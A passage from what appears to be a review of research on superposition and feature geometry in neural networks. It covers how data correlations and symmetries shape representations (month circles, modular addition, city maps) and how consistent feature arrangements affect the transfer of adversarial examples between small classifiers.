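It is harder to judge how widely the network relies on linear structure. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues classified the 522 most frequent words as readable by a linear decoder despite overlapping with others, and another 4,073 as readable only by a nonlinear one. More than half the vocabulary fell in neither group. Any nonzero overlap also meets their definition, so some of the 522 may have nearly a whole dimension each. As the bottleneck widened, the months became almost perpendicular, while the rarer Roman numerals still lay in order.

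The results also depend on sample length. Longer samples contain more words from the same topic, which strengthens the correlations and increases the share of the reconstruction that a linear decoder can match.

### Circles without co-occurrence

A network's representations can form a circle even when its inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, showing it each pair of numbers only once, so no two numbers occurred together more often than any others. Their representations still formed circles because the network had learned sines and cosines that it could use for the addition.

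Features can be presence-coding or value-coding. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as an angle or a latitude, and a linear function can recover it. Plotting examples by two such quantities produces a circle or a map even without superposition.

A second network learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, and a linear function of its city vectors predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing those directions reduced it to 22 percent. In the addition network, the same two changes left accuracy at 94 and 3 percent, respectively.

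They suggest checking whether a pattern matches how the features co-occur. That test works in these experiments, where the data either have correlations or don't, but it is less conclusive for a language model, where the same feature may combine both kinds of coding, as Prieto and colleagues suggest for cities.

Co-occurrence can also shape geometry indirectly. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in word-embedding models, and their predictions matched large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence containing two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that controls the statistics of many words. The season is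 a natural candidate, since the months' co-occurrence with words like "snow" and "harvest" would still reveal their order.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. The months have the symmetry of a 12-step cycle, and a rotational symmetry explains a spherical arrangement of celestial objects found in language models. As with the symmetric covariances in the linear model, the regular shapes come from symmetry in the data.

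### How much freedom uniform data leave

If all the features are alike, swapping any two columns of W leaves the loss unchanged. A theory of packing can therefore predict a hexagon but not which features are neighbours. Up to rotation and reflection, there are 60 ways to place six labelled features at the corners of a regular hexagon, and all 60 give the same loss.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how correlations reduce this freedom. They used a classifier with a linear bottleneck, not the ReLU autoencoder, and trained it to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starts and listed the cosines between class vectors in each network. They then correlated the lists for each of the 45 pairs of networks. A correlation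 of 1 means that the classes have the same relative arrangement in both networks.

| Inputs | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Linked in pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Correlated around a cycle | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Linked pairs settled at right angles but left the rest of the arrangement free. The cyclic correlations fixed the order of all the classes.

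The arrangement of features determines which small changes to an input will fool a network, so changes designed for one network fool another only if the two arrangements match. With seven classes in two dimensions, these changes transferred between networks 5 percent of the time for uncorrelated inputs and 98 percent of the time for cyclic ones.

The value of 0.18 is a little puzzling, because the average would be zero if the classes were interchangeable and the runs independent. The results for 90 classes vary too little for chance to explain 0.17. Something in the set-up probably distinguished the classes, such as a shared training set or a fixed rule for breaking ties.

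Stevinson and colleagues explain the trend by interference avoidance, in which features that are often active together arrange themselves to interfere as little as possible. This and constructive interference can both hold because the tasks differ. A classifier has to tell apart classes whose evidence appears together, while an autoencoder can use one feature to help reconstruct another. The similarity measure can't be used to distinguish between the explanations, because either one would make different runs similar.

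The arrangement of features can become arbitrary again when the structure in the data stops mattering. Image classifiers trained from scratch on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 arranged the classes consistently from run to run. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of images, accuracy was close to 100 percent and almost no classes were confused. The class vectors were about equally spaced, and their order was random.

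### Deformed polytopes or a different regime

Elhage and colleagues studied a pentagon with one unusual feature and interpreted unequal data as deforming the uniform shapes or causing a switch between them. Several results extend this interpretation to correlated features. Four features in two dimensions still form a square, the two sets of ten fit an arrangement of ten digons, and the 12 months still form opposite pairs when there are enough dimensions. In each case, correlation mainly affects which features share a dimension. The loss r/3 also predicts this when a network can pair features that are rarely active together.

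Other results can't be described as deformed polytopes. When pairs of features merge, the network no longer distinguishes the two features in each pair, so the result is not a deformed hexagon. Months that often occur together sit next to each other on the circle, but a packing theory for independent features gives no reason for this order. The network also recovers "Beatles" better from an input with many words than from the word alone, which rearranging a polytope can't explain. In these cases overlaps between features help the network, and PCA is a better first approximation than any packing problem.

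Both regimes exist. In small networks, the switch between them may depend on whether digons can hold all the features, since that is when it happened in the example with 12 months. With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, digons can hold only a fifth of the words, and many words share topics, so the PCA-like regime should be much more important. Language models probably resemble the word example more than the month example, but a bag of words leaves out word order and everything a model computes from it.

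Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. Cowsik and colleagues suggest starting with features whose correlations form a sparse graph, a case that might be simple enough to calculate the loss exactly.
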